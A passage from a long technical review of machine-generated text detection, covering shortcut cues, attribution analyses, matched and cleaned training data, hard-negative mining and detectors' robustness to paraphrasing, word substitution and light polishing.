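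The paper also describes how it combines the classifiers in two incompatible ways. Its methods section says that the classifiers' probabilities are averaged and compared with 0.5, but its results section says that the classifiers take a majority vote. Suppose three classifiers give a text a 45% probability of being machine text and the fourth gives 95%. The average is 57.5%, so averaging labels the text "machine", while a majority vote labels it "human" by three to one. A vote among four classifiers can also tie, so it needs a tie-breaking rule.

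### What SHAP attributes to each property

Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to find out which properties the classifiers relied on. For a single prediction, SHAP scores each property by how much the classifier's output changes when that property's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the values could be revealed. The scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the classifier's average prediction.

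For the classifier trained on PAN, part-of-speech diversity, which measures how evenly a text uses nouns, verbs and other word classes, had by far the largest shares. For the classifier trained on COLING, the number of paragraphs and the text's compressibility ranked highest. Pudasaini and colleagues infer that the classifiers learned traits of the corpora rather than signs of machine authorship, because those signs should be the same in every corpus.

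The number of paragraphs looks like an artifact of the corpus. The program counts every stretch of text between line breaks as a paragraph. Correctly labelled human texts have a median of 17 paragraphs but only 212 words, or roughly 12 words per paragraph. People rarely write paragraphs that short, so some of the human sources probably have a line break at the end of every printed line. Machine texts that the classifier recognised and human texts that it wrongly flagged both have a median of one paragraph. Doughman and colleagues had already found that white space was one of the cues a RoBERTa detector used, and Ochab and colleagues mention that extra spaces can reveal how someone processed a text.

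Compressibility is the compressed size of a text divided by its original size, so repetitive texts have a low ratio. The median ratios are almost the same for recognised machine texts (0.510) and recognised human ones (0.518), but the means are further apart, at 0.535 and 0.628. Very short texts may account for much of the gap between the means, since the compression program adds 18 bytes to every file, which can give a short text a high ratio even if its language isn't varied. The most common length among the missed machine texts is 14 words, and for a text that short the extra bytes amount to about a fifth of its length.

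Part-of-speech diversity has a different problem, because some of the reported averages are higher than its definition allows. The paper defines it as the entropy of the word classes in a text, which can be at most log₂ K for K classes, or 5.2 for the 36 classes that Pu and colleagues used. The averages for PAN are plausible, at 2.3 for human texts and 2.2 for machine texts, but both averages for COLING are about 12, which would require some 4,000 word classes. The program probably calculated something else for COLING, perhaps the number of different classes in a text. If so, the classifiers trained on PAN received their most important input on the wrong scale, and some of XGBoost's 30-point loss comes from a measurement error. This error can't fully explain the poor transfer, because the combined classifiers still did well on Ghostbuster, where the averages are about 13.

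### Whether different cues mean artefacts

Even with correct measurements, SHAP would give only weak evidence that the detectors had learned artefacts. A spam filter for English emails and one for French emails rely on different words, but neither has necessarily learned an artefact. PAN contains fairly recent models' imitations of old novels, while COLING contains answers, abstracts and reviews by dozens of mostly older models. A good detector might need different cues for each.

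SHAP also divides credit among properties that overlap. Counts of words, characters, distinct words and very common words all rise with the length of a text, so a classifier can depend heavily on length without any one of these counts ranking first. A small change in the corpus can then alter the ranking.

A more direct check is whether human and machine texts differ on a property in the same direction in every corpus. The table shows averages from Pudasaini and colleagues for all three corpora, with human texts first and machine texts second.

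| Property | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 26.4 / 17.9 | 7.1 / 3.8 | 12.6 / 9.1 |
| Compressed size / original size | 0.489 / 0.482 | 0.591 / 0.542 | 0.485 / 0.463 |
| Variation in sentence length | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 14.1 / 6.4 | 5.3 / 4.5 | 5.8 / 4.4 |
| Different words / all words | 0.555 / 0.590 | 0.626 / 0.608 | 0.494 / 0.494 |
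| Modal verbs per 100 words | 1.5 / 0.9 | 1.2 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 1.1 |

The last two rows support the paper's conclusion. Machine texts have a more varied vocabulary than human texts in PAN but a less varied one in COLING, and the difference in modal verbs ("can", "should") also reverses. A classifier that learned either cue on one corpus would be misled by it on the other.

The properties in the first four rows differ between human and machine texts in the same direction in all three corpora, and they include the two that ranked highest for COLING. Human texts are longer on average, which gives them more room for paragraphs and mistakes. Dividing by the number of words doesn't change the direction of the differences, but it nearly removes the gap in mistakes for Ghostbuster, where human texts have about 9.8 per 1,000 words and machine texts 9.2.

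A cue may work on several benchmarks and still be a poor basis for a detector. For example, people can easily change the number of paragraphs in a text, and copying the text from a PDF or an email can change it without anyone noticing.

Attribution is most useful for suggesting which cue to test. Dingfelder and Riess also used SHAP, and in one of Claude's abstracts the words of the stock opening were among the ten tokens with the largest shares. They then added the opening to human texts and saw the labels change, which is much stronger evidence than attribution. The same test on COLING would delete every line break from the human texts and run the random forest again. If it then flagged nearly all of them instead of 74%, that would show the line breaks had kept the rest from being flagged.

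## Matched and cleaned training texts

The obvious way to keep a classifier from relying on typos, stock openings and line breaks is to pair each human text with a machine text of the same topic, genre and length, and to delete any other cues to the source. Cleaning the DetectRL abstracts did not help a detector perform better on outside texts, but that experiment removed only one kind of cue from one genre. Xia and colleagues tried matching and cleaning on a much larger scale.

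### Half a million machine texts

They sampled 3,000 human texts from each of four genres: scientific abstracts, news articles, Amazon reviews and answers to factual questions. Seven open models, including Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, then wrote counterparts to all 12,000 texts with six kinds of prompt, which makes 504,000 machine texts. The prompts were:

- a plain request with the title or a similar description
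- the same request plus "let's think step by step"
- a worked example that explains, step by step, how to write one particular human text
- an instruction to imitate the style of a human text
- three human texts as examples
- a request to criticise and revise the first draft, up to three times, until the model judged it more human-sounding than the original

The cleaning rules differed between the two sides.

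| Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|
| Duplicates, non-English texts and very short texts removed | Openings such as "Certainly!" removed |
| Web addresses, email addresses and emojis removed | Section titles, bullet points and numbered lists removed |
| Article dates removed | Placeholders such as "[your name]" removed |
| Punctuation and spacing normalised | Asterisks, hash signs and triple dashes removed |
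| | Ratings, character counts and notes about the writing process removed |
| | DeepSeek's reasoning before the answer removed |

The paper mentions normalising punctuation and spacing only for the human texts. If the machine texts were not normalised too, a curly quotation mark or a double space could still identify them, and the cleaning would have created that cue. Running both sets of texts through the same program is safer.

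The lengths match only roughly. Many of the prompts stated a character count, but those with three examples or a style to imitate did not, and models don't reliably follow such requests. In one pair, the human review of a TV antenna has 859 characters, but Llama wrote about 290 when given that number. When Epoch AI, a research institute, used GPT-5.5, the model wrote about 1.5 times the requested length. Epoch's researchers cut the long passages at the end of a sentence, but then only GPT-5.5's passages stopped mid-thought, so they removed the last sentences of the other passages too.

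The antenna reviews also differ in content. The human reviewer mentions a husband holding the antenna up, a two-storey ceiling and a free sample. Llama's review praises the reception and the easy setup. Matching by topic does not remove such differences, so a detector could use them.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training condition

Xia and colleagues trained two detectors for each of the 168 combinations of genre, model and prompt, one based on a multilingual RoBERTa and one on DeBERTa, a related network. Most of the detectors were right more than 97% of the time on held-out texts from the same combination, so plenty of usable differences between human and machine texts remained after cleaning.

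However, when Llama had seen three human news articles before writing its own, the two detectors labelled only 79% and 78% of the texts correctly, even though they had trained on exactly this kind of text. The same prompt made no difference with the smallest Qwen model, and both detectors scored above 99.8%. Llama may be better at imitating examples.

Outside their own combination, the detectors did worse:

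- **Other prompts:** Accuracy was 80% to 89% when either the training texts or the test texts came from the three-example prompt. The other prompts made little difference.
- **Other models:** Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama's text.
- **Other genres:** Detectors trained on abstracts were right only 57% of the time on news, where guessing would give 50%. Training on reviews or answers worked better.

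Matching and cleaning therefore did not produce detectors that work everywhere. However, the detectors were small networks, each trained on only about 1,500 pairs from a single genre, model and prompt.

### Eighty features and one correlation

To find out why accuracy fell, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, such as the share of passive verbs. For each feature f, they calculated the average gap between human and machine texts in the training data and in the test data, and subtracted one from the other:

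Δ = (f_human − f_machine) in training − (f_human − f_machine) in the test

They then calculated the absolute Pearson correlation between Δ and accuracy over many combinations of training and test data. A value of 1 would mean that accuracy rises or falls linearly with the shift in that feature.

The highest overall correlation was 0.416, for the past tense when DeBERTa detectors were tested on text from other models. The square of that correlation is about 0.17, so the feature accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For RoBERTa detectors trained on the same texts, the pronoun "it" had the highest correlation, at 0.385. Across genres, passive voice had the highest correlation for both networks, but it was below 0.3. Across prompts, no feature exceeded 0.12.

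The formula may be partly responsible for these low values. Suppose that human texts have three more passives per 100 words than machine texts in genre A and one more in genre B, and that accuracy is 99% within each genre but 80% when a classifier is trained on one genre and tested on the other. The shift is +2 from A to B and −2 from B to A. Accuracy is equally low at both values, so the correlation is zero even if the passives cause the whole loss. As written, the formula detects only features that make transfer harder in one direction than in the other. Transfer to and from the three-example prompt was hard, which may be why the correlations across prompts are weak.

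Testing 80 features at the usual 5% level would make about four look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature needs a p-value below 0.000625. Across models, 15 features remained significant for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa, but across genres none did. Xia and colleagues suggest that a broad shift in the texts, rather than one dominant feature, causes the losses between genres.

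That may be right, but the test across genres was also much weaker. It had 4 × 4 combinations of genres for each of seven models, or 112 data points, while the test across prompts had 1,008. As a result, passive voice passed the correction across prompts with a correlation of 0.109 and failed it across genres with 0.296. (Even the p-values that passed are too optimistic, because each detector contributes several data points.)

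Some correlations within a single genre and model exceed 0.7. For Llama's reviews, the number of short sentences correlated strongly with accuracy, mainly because detectors trained on the worked-example prompt did badly on reviews from other prompts. That prompt always contained the same human review, of a gas dryer, so the machine reviews written from it may all share that review's rhythm and phrasing. Any trait they copied from it would then correlate with the drop in accuracy, whether or not the detectors used that trait.

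Xia and colleagues acknowledge that correlations cannot establish causes. To test for a cause, researchers could rewrite passive sentences in the abstracts until the gap in passive use between human and machine texts is the same as in news, change nothing else, and retrain the classifier. If accuracy on news rose well above 57%, the passives were part of the problem. If it stayed at 57%, passive voice is only correlated with other differences between abstracts and news, such as the abstracts' lack of quotations and personal names.

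### Mirrors of the texts a detector gets wrong

Training on random pairs may also be inefficient. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a method that uses a detector's mistakes to choose new training texts. Emi and Spero work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, so their results are a vendor's claims about its own product.

They found that adding random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 texts per genre, and that accuracy never got above 98%. Their explanation is that most texts are trivially easy to classify, so training on them hardly changes the detector. To find harder texts, they proceeded as follows:

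1. They trained a detector on about 360,000 human and machine texts.
2. They ran it on a pool of roughly 28 million human texts from 2021 or earlier and collected the ones it labelled as machine text.
3. For up to 10,000 of these per genre, they had a language model write a "mirror", a text with the same topic and length and sometimes the same opening sentences.
4. They added the human texts and their mirrors to the training data, retrained, and repeated the process until the detector stopped improving.

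This is called *hard-negative mining*, because human texts are the negative class and the mined ones are hard for the detector to classify. The mirrors are necessary because the mined texts may share a topic, and without mirrors the detector could learn to label texts on that topic as human.

In the invented typo example, the classifier flags every human text without a typo or slang word, so none of the mined texts contain one. If the developers mine as many human texts as they started with and add the same number of mirrors, the share of human training texts with a typo or slang word falls from 90% to 45%. The absence of one then adds ln(0.55/0.95) = −0.55 to the score instead of −2.25, so the content cue, worth 0.62, can outweigh it. The false-positive rate on the original kind of text falls from 10% to 3.5%, but the share of missed machine texts rises from 5% to 38%, because the content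 cue is weak and mining doesn't improve it.

Emi and Spero report much larger gains on real texts. The table gives false-positive rates on human texts that they excluded from the mining.

| Genre | Before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Second-language writing | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Email (not in the training data) | 6.60% | 0.00% |
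| All genres, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

The email row is the most interesting because it is the table's only out-of-distribution test. But the report's text gives 0.8% for the same detector on the full email collection, which would still be a large improvement on 6.60%.

The table also doesn't show whether the lower rates led to more missed machine text. Any increase was probably small on familiar texts, because the final detector caught over 97% of the text from each of eight models at a 1% false-positive rate.

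A detector with a strict threshold can miss many machine texts of an unfamiliar kind. The Decoder (2026) reports Pangram's claim that its current version, Pangram 4, makes one mistake per 24,000 documents. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested that version on passages from mathematical papers, using research credits from the company. Pangram 4 flagged one of 3,000 human passages, but it caught only 36% of the proofs by leading models, even when it received the papers' original typesetting code. With a threshold that allowed a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught 87.5%. Pangram 4 therefore ranked the proofs fairly well, but its default threshold was too strict for them. Pangram excludes mathematical prompts from its own evaluation.

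### Human texts from slang to edited prose

If a detector flags careful writing because its human training texts were careless, adding careful human texts should help. Pangram's pool included 165,000 texts by second-language writers. Emi and Spero report no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of training, and a false positive rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by Asian university students. A true rate of about 3% could still produce no errors in 91 essays, but even 3% is far below the 61% average that Liang and colleagues found for earlier detectors.

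Emi and Spero attribute the gain to the composition of their training data. But they do not report a detector trained without the second-language texts, so the gain could also come from the amount of data or from the mining. A fair test would train two detectors on the same number of pairs, one with only casual human texts and the other with human texts ranging from slang to edited prose.

The machine texts need the same range. In the typo example, mining made the *absence* of a typo nearly meaningless, but a typo still adds 2.20 to the score, because few machine texts contain one. Anyone could still disguise a machine text by misspelling a word. Developers would have to add careless machine text as well. (The next section covers training on reworded texts.)

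### More genres and more generators

In *MAGE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much variety in the training texts helps. They took human texts from ten datasets, including Reddit opinions, news, stories and scientific abstracts, and had 27 language models write counterparts. The table shows the results for their best detector, a fine-tuned network called Longformer.

| Training and test texts | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed | AUROC |
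|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset and one model, same in the test | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.99 |
| All datasets and models, same in the test | 17.2% | 1.7% | 0.99 |
| Test on a model family left out of training | 16.7% | 10.1% | 0.95 |
| Test on a dataset left out of training | 62.0% | 1.3% | 0.93 |

Even after training on nine sources, the detector labelled most human texts from the tenth as machine text. It may have learned what its human sources look like and treated everything else as machine-written. If so, variety among the human texts matters more than variety among the generators. Each human text also had counterparts from many models, so an excess of machine text in training may have made the detector more likely to label any text as machine-written.

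The AUROC of 0.93 suggests that the threshold was a large part of the problem. Li and colleagues found that using 0.1% of the data from the new domain made up for much of the loss. But a developer first has to notice the problem, which may not be apparent from the detector's scores. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) repeated the test with left-out datasets on the same collection, and 99.4% of the scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95. The detector confidently labeled most of the human texts from unfamiliar sources as machine-written. Pooling several benchmarks did not fully solve the problem.

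Varied training texts remove some cues. Li and colleagues found clear linguistic differences between human and machine text within one domain, but these shrank as they added domains and models. The remaining cues may still work better in some genres than in others. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text, one trained detector did best on law, another on news, encyclopedia entries and answers, and a third on literature.

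Huang and colleagues got the most encouraging result, using a much closer match than a shared title. They gave language models a whole mathematical paper except for one passage and asked them to write that passage in the paper's style. Fifteen models produced about 92,000 passages this way. A detector with 27 billion parameters, trained on the extracted text, identified 88% of the leading models' proofs and 92% of their prose at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On four outside benchmarks, including one of peer reviews, it identified between 82% and 100% of the machine text at the same false-positive rate.

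So a classifier trained on one kind of writing does not have to transfer to others as poorly as the one trained on abstracts did to news. Huang and colleagues used a far larger network, many more pairs and more generators, and they set their threshold on about 350,000 human passages. Their experiment does not show which of these explains the better result.

The result suggests that converting text to page images is a useful way to clean it. One version of the detector read the typesetting code, and another read an image of the finished page. When the researchers left one model out of training and tested on that model's text, the detection rate for proofs fell by 11.0 points with the code and by 6.8 with the image. They suspect that the first version had partly learned how each model marks up formulas in the code. Rendering the page removes those differences from both human and machine passages.

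Close matching cannot remove every shortcut. To be sure that people wrote the human texts, developers use texts from before ChatGPT, but the detector's underlying network may have been pretrained on them. Huang and colleagues warn that the detector might then rely partly on whether a text is familiar from pretraining. New human writing would lack this cue, and a test on old texts would not reveal the problem.

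They also checked whether their detectors used content. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate how similar each machine passage was to the human original. The detectors caught passages with equivalent content almost as often as the others, and they flagged none of the human proofs that the model rated as wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to how a passage is written. Matched pairs encourage this, because the more closely two texts agree in content, the less there is besides style for a detector to learn from.

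## Tests with reworded text, and training on it

The two texts in a matched pair share a topic but make different claims, so rewording a single text controls the content more closely. If a detector labels the sloppy noodle review "human" and the tidy version "machine", the difference in style must be the cause, since both versions contain the same complaint about cold soup.

An unchanged label is harder to interpret, because the detector may have used either the content or a style cue that survived the rewording. Surviving style cues could explain why 95% of Creanga and Dinu's machine texts remained detectable after a language model had rewritten them.

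Who does the rewording also matters. A human editor adds no machine text, but a language model that rewords a human article chooses some of the words, so a detector that labels the result "machine" is partly right. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the label should describe who decided what to say or who chose the words. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) counts a model's rephrasing of a human document as machine text, while *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) counts a human article that a model has polished as human text. To do well by both standards, a detector would have to measure how much the model had changed.

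### Changed capitals, spellings and paraphrases

The RAID benchmark also includes altered versions of its machine texts, made in eleven ways such as paraphrasing, substituting words and changing spellings. A high score on RAID may not mean that a detector works on unfamiliar text, because the benchmark dates from 2024, its generators are now several generations old, and some developers train on part of it. RAID is still hard at a strict threshold, though. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best detector that Huang and colleagues compared caught 84.9% of RAID's texts from six chat models.

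Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, 2026) used RAID to test seven detectors that rely on predictability. They set each detector's threshold on separate human texts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows the share of machine texts that each of four detectors caught, with 5,149 texts per alteration. Figures in brackets are for the same detectors after a correction called clipping.

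| Detector | Changed capitals | Alternative spellings | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 22% (53%) | 40% (63%) | 28% (36%) |
| Log-likelihood | 45% (46%) | 59% (59%) | 28% (28%) |
| Entropy gap | 65% (69%) | 73% (73%) | 76% (76%) |
| Binoculars | 74% (75%) | 79% (79%) | 81% (81%) |

Rank is the average position of the text's tokens in the language model's ranked predictions, and log-likelihood is perplexity on a logarithmic scale. Like Binoculars, the entropy gap accounts for the surprise expected at each point in the text, but it subtracts expected surprise from actual surprise instead of dividing.

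Paraphrasing hurt detection by log-likelihood far more than alternative spellings did, but Binoculars and the entropy gap performed about equally well on both. A paraphrase probably adds less common phrasing throughout the text, which raises the actual and the expected surprise together. Alternative spellings change only scattered words, and the new spellings are still correct. Real misspellings such as "nite" might lower detection rates further.

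The number of changed tokens is a poor predictor of their effect on detection. Binoculars detected 74% of the texts with up to 5% of their tokens changed, 83% of those with 5% to 10% changed, and 61% of those with 10% to 20% changed. The kinds of alteration differ between these groups, and some seem to reduce detection more per token than others.

Rank does badly because a few unlikely tokens can dominate the average. Suppose a machine text has 200 tokens, each the tenth most likely at its position, so the average rank is 10. If someone changes the capitals in two words and the new tokens rank 20,000th, the average rises to about 210. Clipping limits how much any single token can count as evidence of a human writer. Clipping ranks at 1,000 would reduce the average in this example to about 20.

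Part of a detector's apparent dependence on a shortcut therefore comes from how it adds up its evidence. But the bracketed figures are somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues tuned a separate limit for each alteration, and a developer rarely knows which alteration to expect.

### How much replacement hides the source

Li and colleagues also proved how much replacement can make detection impossible. In their model of text, the probability of each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. An editor then replaces each machine token with probability ε, using whatever words they like. The distance between machine text and human text is

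D₀ = min over human writers of [ max over contexts s and tokens x of log( p_machine(x | s) / p_human(x | s) ) ]

Reliable detection is impossible, however long the text is, once

ε ≥ 1 − e^(−D₀)

Below this limit, there is a test whose two error rates both approach zero as the text gets longer.

A made-up case with two words illustrates the limit. Where either word would fit, the machine writes "crucial" 60% of the time and "important" 40% of the time, while a human writer uses "crucial" 30% of the time and "important" 70%. The largest ratio is 0.60/0.30 = 2, so the limit is ε = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If an editor replaces a random half of the machine's words with "important", "crucial" falls to 30% and "important" rises to 70%. These are the human writer's proportions, so word choice can no longer be used to identify the text's source.

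This is a worst case, because the editor has to know the human proportions and match them everywhere. An editor that is also a language model may choose words in the same proportions as the original machine text. If it also chooses "crucial" 60% of the time, the share stays at 60% no matter how many words it replaces. This difference between editors may explain why some studies find that rewording defeats detectors and others find that it barely affects them.

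In a second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced 20% of each machine text with randomly placed human passages. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 92.0% to 58.8%, but clipping raised it to 85.7%. For five of the seven detectors, clipping slightly lowered the detection rate on unaltered machine text. The inserted passages also change the content, so this experiment tests mixed authorship more than style.

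### Low false-positive rates in "Beyond Easy Wins"

SHIELD, the benchmark that Ayoobi and colleagues built for *Beyond Easy Wins*, contains 87,500 human documents from before 2021 and 612,500 rephrasings of them by seven small open models. The documents range from Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts to product reviews and Reddit answers. Since each machine text rephrases a human one, the two classes should have much the same content.

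Instead of a detection rate at one fixed false-positive rate, Ayoobi and colleagues report a weighted average over all of them,

weighted AUROC = Σₜ w(t) × TPR(t), with w(t) proportional to e^(−kt) and k = 20 ln 2

where TPR(t) is the share of machine texts caught at false-positive rate t. (The sum stands for an integral.) The weight halves with every five percentage points, so a detector gains little from good performance at a false-positive rate of 30%. A detector that guesses scores about 0.07 on this measure, compared with 0.5 on ordinary AUROC.

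The next table gives the results for text from Llama 3.1 8B, before and after software exchanged some of the individual words.

| Detector | AUROC | Weighted AUROC | AUROC, words exchanged | Weighted AUROC, words exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.836 | 0.447 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.946 | 0.803 | 0.822 | 0.478 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.822 | 0.361 | 0.412 | 0.084 |
| RADAR | 0.798 | 0.423 | 0.881 | 0.523 |

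On the unaltered texts, Binoculars has the higher AUROC, but Fast-DetectGPT does better at low false-positive rates. After words are replaced, log-likelihood ranks machine text as more human than the human text, and it is barely better than guessing at low false-positive rates. The new words fit their context but are not always synonyms, so some of the claims may also have changed.

RADAR, a detector trained together with a paraphrasing model, improved when software replaced words in the machine texts. Its training may have made it robust to such changes. But it also flagged 96% of the "Gen Z" slang sentences that Basu and colleagues tested, so it may respond to unusual wording no matter who wrote it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the software altered only the machine texts. Replacing words in the human texts too, and checking whether RADAR then flagged more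 of them, would settle the question.

SHIELD also scores stability, meaning how much a detector's false-positive rate varies between kinds of text. A detector in real use has one threshold, but SHIELD picks the best threshold for each kind of text before comparing the rates. Suppose a detector needs a threshold of 0.3 for reviews and 0.9 for abstracts, and has a false-positive rate of 5% with each. It would get a perfect stability score even if neither threshold worked for both. A better measure would use the same threshold for all kinds of text and report how much the false-positive rate varies.

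### Arabic articles after a light polish

All these tests alter machine text to see whether detectors miss it. Almohaimeed and colleagues looked for the opposite error. They collected 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier and asked ten language models to polish 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of each. They then checked how often detectors labelled the results as machine text.

Originality.AI, a commercial detector, was the most accurate on unpolished articles. The researchers had to run its checks by hand, so they used 100 of the 400 articles. The table shows its results after six of the models had polished "10%" of the text. Word overlap is the number of distinct words found in both versions divided by the number found in either, averaged over all 400 articles.

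| Model that polished the articles | Word overlap with the original | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 77% |
| Llama 4 | 65% | 29% |
| Mistral | 65% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 | 45% | 88% |

Most of these edits were larger than requested. If a model replaces a share r of the distinct words with new ones, the overlap is (1 − r) / (1 + r), so a true 10% change would leave an overlap of about 82%. Only Claude's edits were that small. By the same formula, Mistral replaced about 21% of the words and Gemma about 38%. Almohaimeed and colleagues also say that Gemma's edits were not minor.

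The amount of editing can't be the whole explanation, since Llama and Mistral changed about equally many words but Originality.AI flagged 29% of Llama's set and 88% of Mistral's. It may recognize Mistral's style better. When Claude 4 Sonnet was the detector, its accuracy on human articles fell most after Llama 3 polished them, from 84% to 58%, whereas Originality.AI flagged only 24% of those articles.

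The exact figures may also be unreliable, because Originality.AI's reported results at 10% and 25% polishing are identical for all ten models, although the texts had changed, sometimes considerably. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the two columns may be a copying error. If the figures belong to the 25% setting, the effect of a light polish could be smaller than reported.

### Human, polished or generated

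A detector that can only label text as human or machine has no good label for an article that a person wrote and a language model polished. Huang and colleagues set the thresholds of their own scientific-text detectors for a false-positive rate of 0.005%, but the detectors still flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that people had written and a language model had polished, which some conferences allow.

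They therefore trained a second set of detectors with three labels. For the new class, "polished", a language model rewrote human passages from scientific papers to make them clearer and more fluent without changing the meaning. The detector outputs three scores, z₀ for human, z₁ for generated and z₂ for polished, and the decision takes two steps. A passage counts as non-human if

log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)) − z₀ ≥ τ

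It then counts as generated if z₁ − z₂ is at least γ, and as polished otherwise. Huang and colleagues set τ so that 0.005% of human passages count as non-human, and γ so that at most 0.1% of polished passages count as generated. The table gives the results on ordinary prose for the version that reads page images.

| True origin | Labelled human | Labelled polished | Labelled generated |
|---|---|---|---|
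| Human | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Human, then polished | 29.3% | 70.6% | 0.1% |
| Generated | 12.3% | 4.2% | 83.5% |

Nearly all the errors are in the writer's favour. The new detectors labelled at most 3% of the polished peer reviews as generated. For mathematical proofs, the image version labelled 69% of the polished passages as human, which is harmless if polishing is allowed.

Each month, the detectors labelled at most 1.1% of the passages from recent scientific papers as polished, but up to 31.1% as generated. Huang and colleagues think this is because people now use language models for much more than polishing. The "polished" class may also be too narrow. All its training examples came from a single instruction, whereas a researcher may ask for several rounds of changes, accept some and rewrite others. The detectors might label such passages as generated because they contain the model's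 wording. In their online demo, Huang and colleagues now merge "polished" with "human" and report only "generated".

A third label helps where the rules allow polishing but forbid generation, because it gives developers a separate error rate to control. But it doesn't remove the ambiguity. A model that heavily rewrites someone's draft could produce nearly the same paragraph as a model that writes from that person's detailed outline, and no detector could tell from the text which had happened.

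A detector that gives a continuous score doesn't need two sharp cutoffs. EditLens, an open detector, estimates how much a model has edited a text. Across several collections of edited text, the rank correlation between its score and the measured amount of editing was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The image-based detector with two labels did equally well, although nobody had trained it to estimate the amount of editing. A correlation of 0.65 is useful for statistics on many texts but too low for judging one student's essay.

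### Teaching a detector to ignore rewording

Developers can also add reworded texts to the training data and keep the original labels. Each text x then appears together with its reworded version r(x), and training minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℓ(f(r(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

A cue that disappears in r(x) no longer lowers the second half of the loss. In the invented typo example, suppose the rewording leaves typos equally common in human and machine texts. The best weight for a typo among the reworded texts is ln 1 = 0, so the classifier has to use the content cue there. But that cue is right only 65% of the time, and rewording the training texts cannot supply a better one.

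Masrour, Emi and Spero, who all work for Pangram Labs, applied this idea in *DAMAGE* (2025) to commercial services that reword machine text to make it look human. They examined 19 rewording tools and sorted them by the quality of their output. Some of the worst added typos, made-up references or strings of question marks. The researchers used only the tools with the most fluent output for training.

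The researchers took educational web texts, had language models write mirrors of them, and ran both through the tools. They cut the results into pieces of about 300 words. Reworded text made up only 0.68% of the final dataset, so they repeated it 18 times. The reworded human texts kept the label "human", although a program had chosen many of their words. If only machine texts had gone through the tools, the detector could have learned to label a tool's typical style "machine". With reworded texts in both classes, that style does not predict the label, so the detector has to use something that survives the rewording, such as the claims or their order.

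The table shows how much machine text each detector caught in tests on student essays, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Original machine essays | Reworded machine essays |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| Same network, no reworded training texts | 100.0% | 95.7% |
| DAMAGE | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The third row is surprising because a network with 12 billion parameters caught 95.7% of the reworded essays after training only on ordinary matched pairs. Training on reworded texts reduced the share it missed from 4.3% to 1.7%.

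At the default thresholds, the gain in detection rate looks much larger, from 73.1% to 97.5%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 0.27% to 3.4%. Lowering the first detector's threshold until its false-positive rate was 5% would have raised its detection rate to 95.7%, so most of the apparent gain probably comes from a more lenient threshold. For a school, a rise from 3 to 34 false accusations per 1,000 honest essays would be a serious problem.

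Masrour and colleagues also tried two variations of the training data. Without the reworded human texts, the detection rate on reworded essays was 96.8% instead of 98.3%, so the balanced labels seem to have helped a little. With texts from all the tools, including the worst, the detection rate rose to 98.9%, but the false-positive rate at the default threshold rose from 3.5% to 6.0%. When the training data includes careless machine text, mistakes are weaker evidence of a human writer, so the classifier wrongly flags more human texts.

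The results include the false-positive rate for untouched human essays, but not for human essays that went through the tools. The missing rate would show whether the detector had learned to ignore rewording or had merely become more likely to label text as machine-written.

It is also uncertain whether the gain carries over to unfamiliar kinds of rewording. Masrour and colleagues say that it does, but their results do not separate the tools used in training from new ones. On RAID, the detection rate rose from 91.6% to 93.0% for paraphrases and from 96.2% to 97.0% for synonyms. These small gains are hard to attribute to the reworded texts, because the final training run also included some RAID data. A cleaner experiment would leave one tool out of training, test on its output, and repeat for each tool.

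Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) ran a small outside test in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They had OpenAI's o1-pro model write 30 articles that avoided known signs of machine text, using a method they designed themselves. Pangram's standard detector caught 27 of the articles, and a version for reworded text caught 29. The second version also wrongly flagged three of 30 human articles, while the standard one flagged two. This is consistent with a modest gain on unfamiliar text, but a difference of two articles could easily be chance.

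### Cues that survive rewording

Some detectors clearly use fragile cues. Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, found that several well-known detectors rely on "linguistic shortcuts" and do much worse when a generator's style shifts towards human writing. Other stylistic patterns seem more durable. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, report that a style-based detector given 100 samples of a model's writing still recognised that model's text after most kinds of rewording, while a meaning-based detector given the same samples did much worse.

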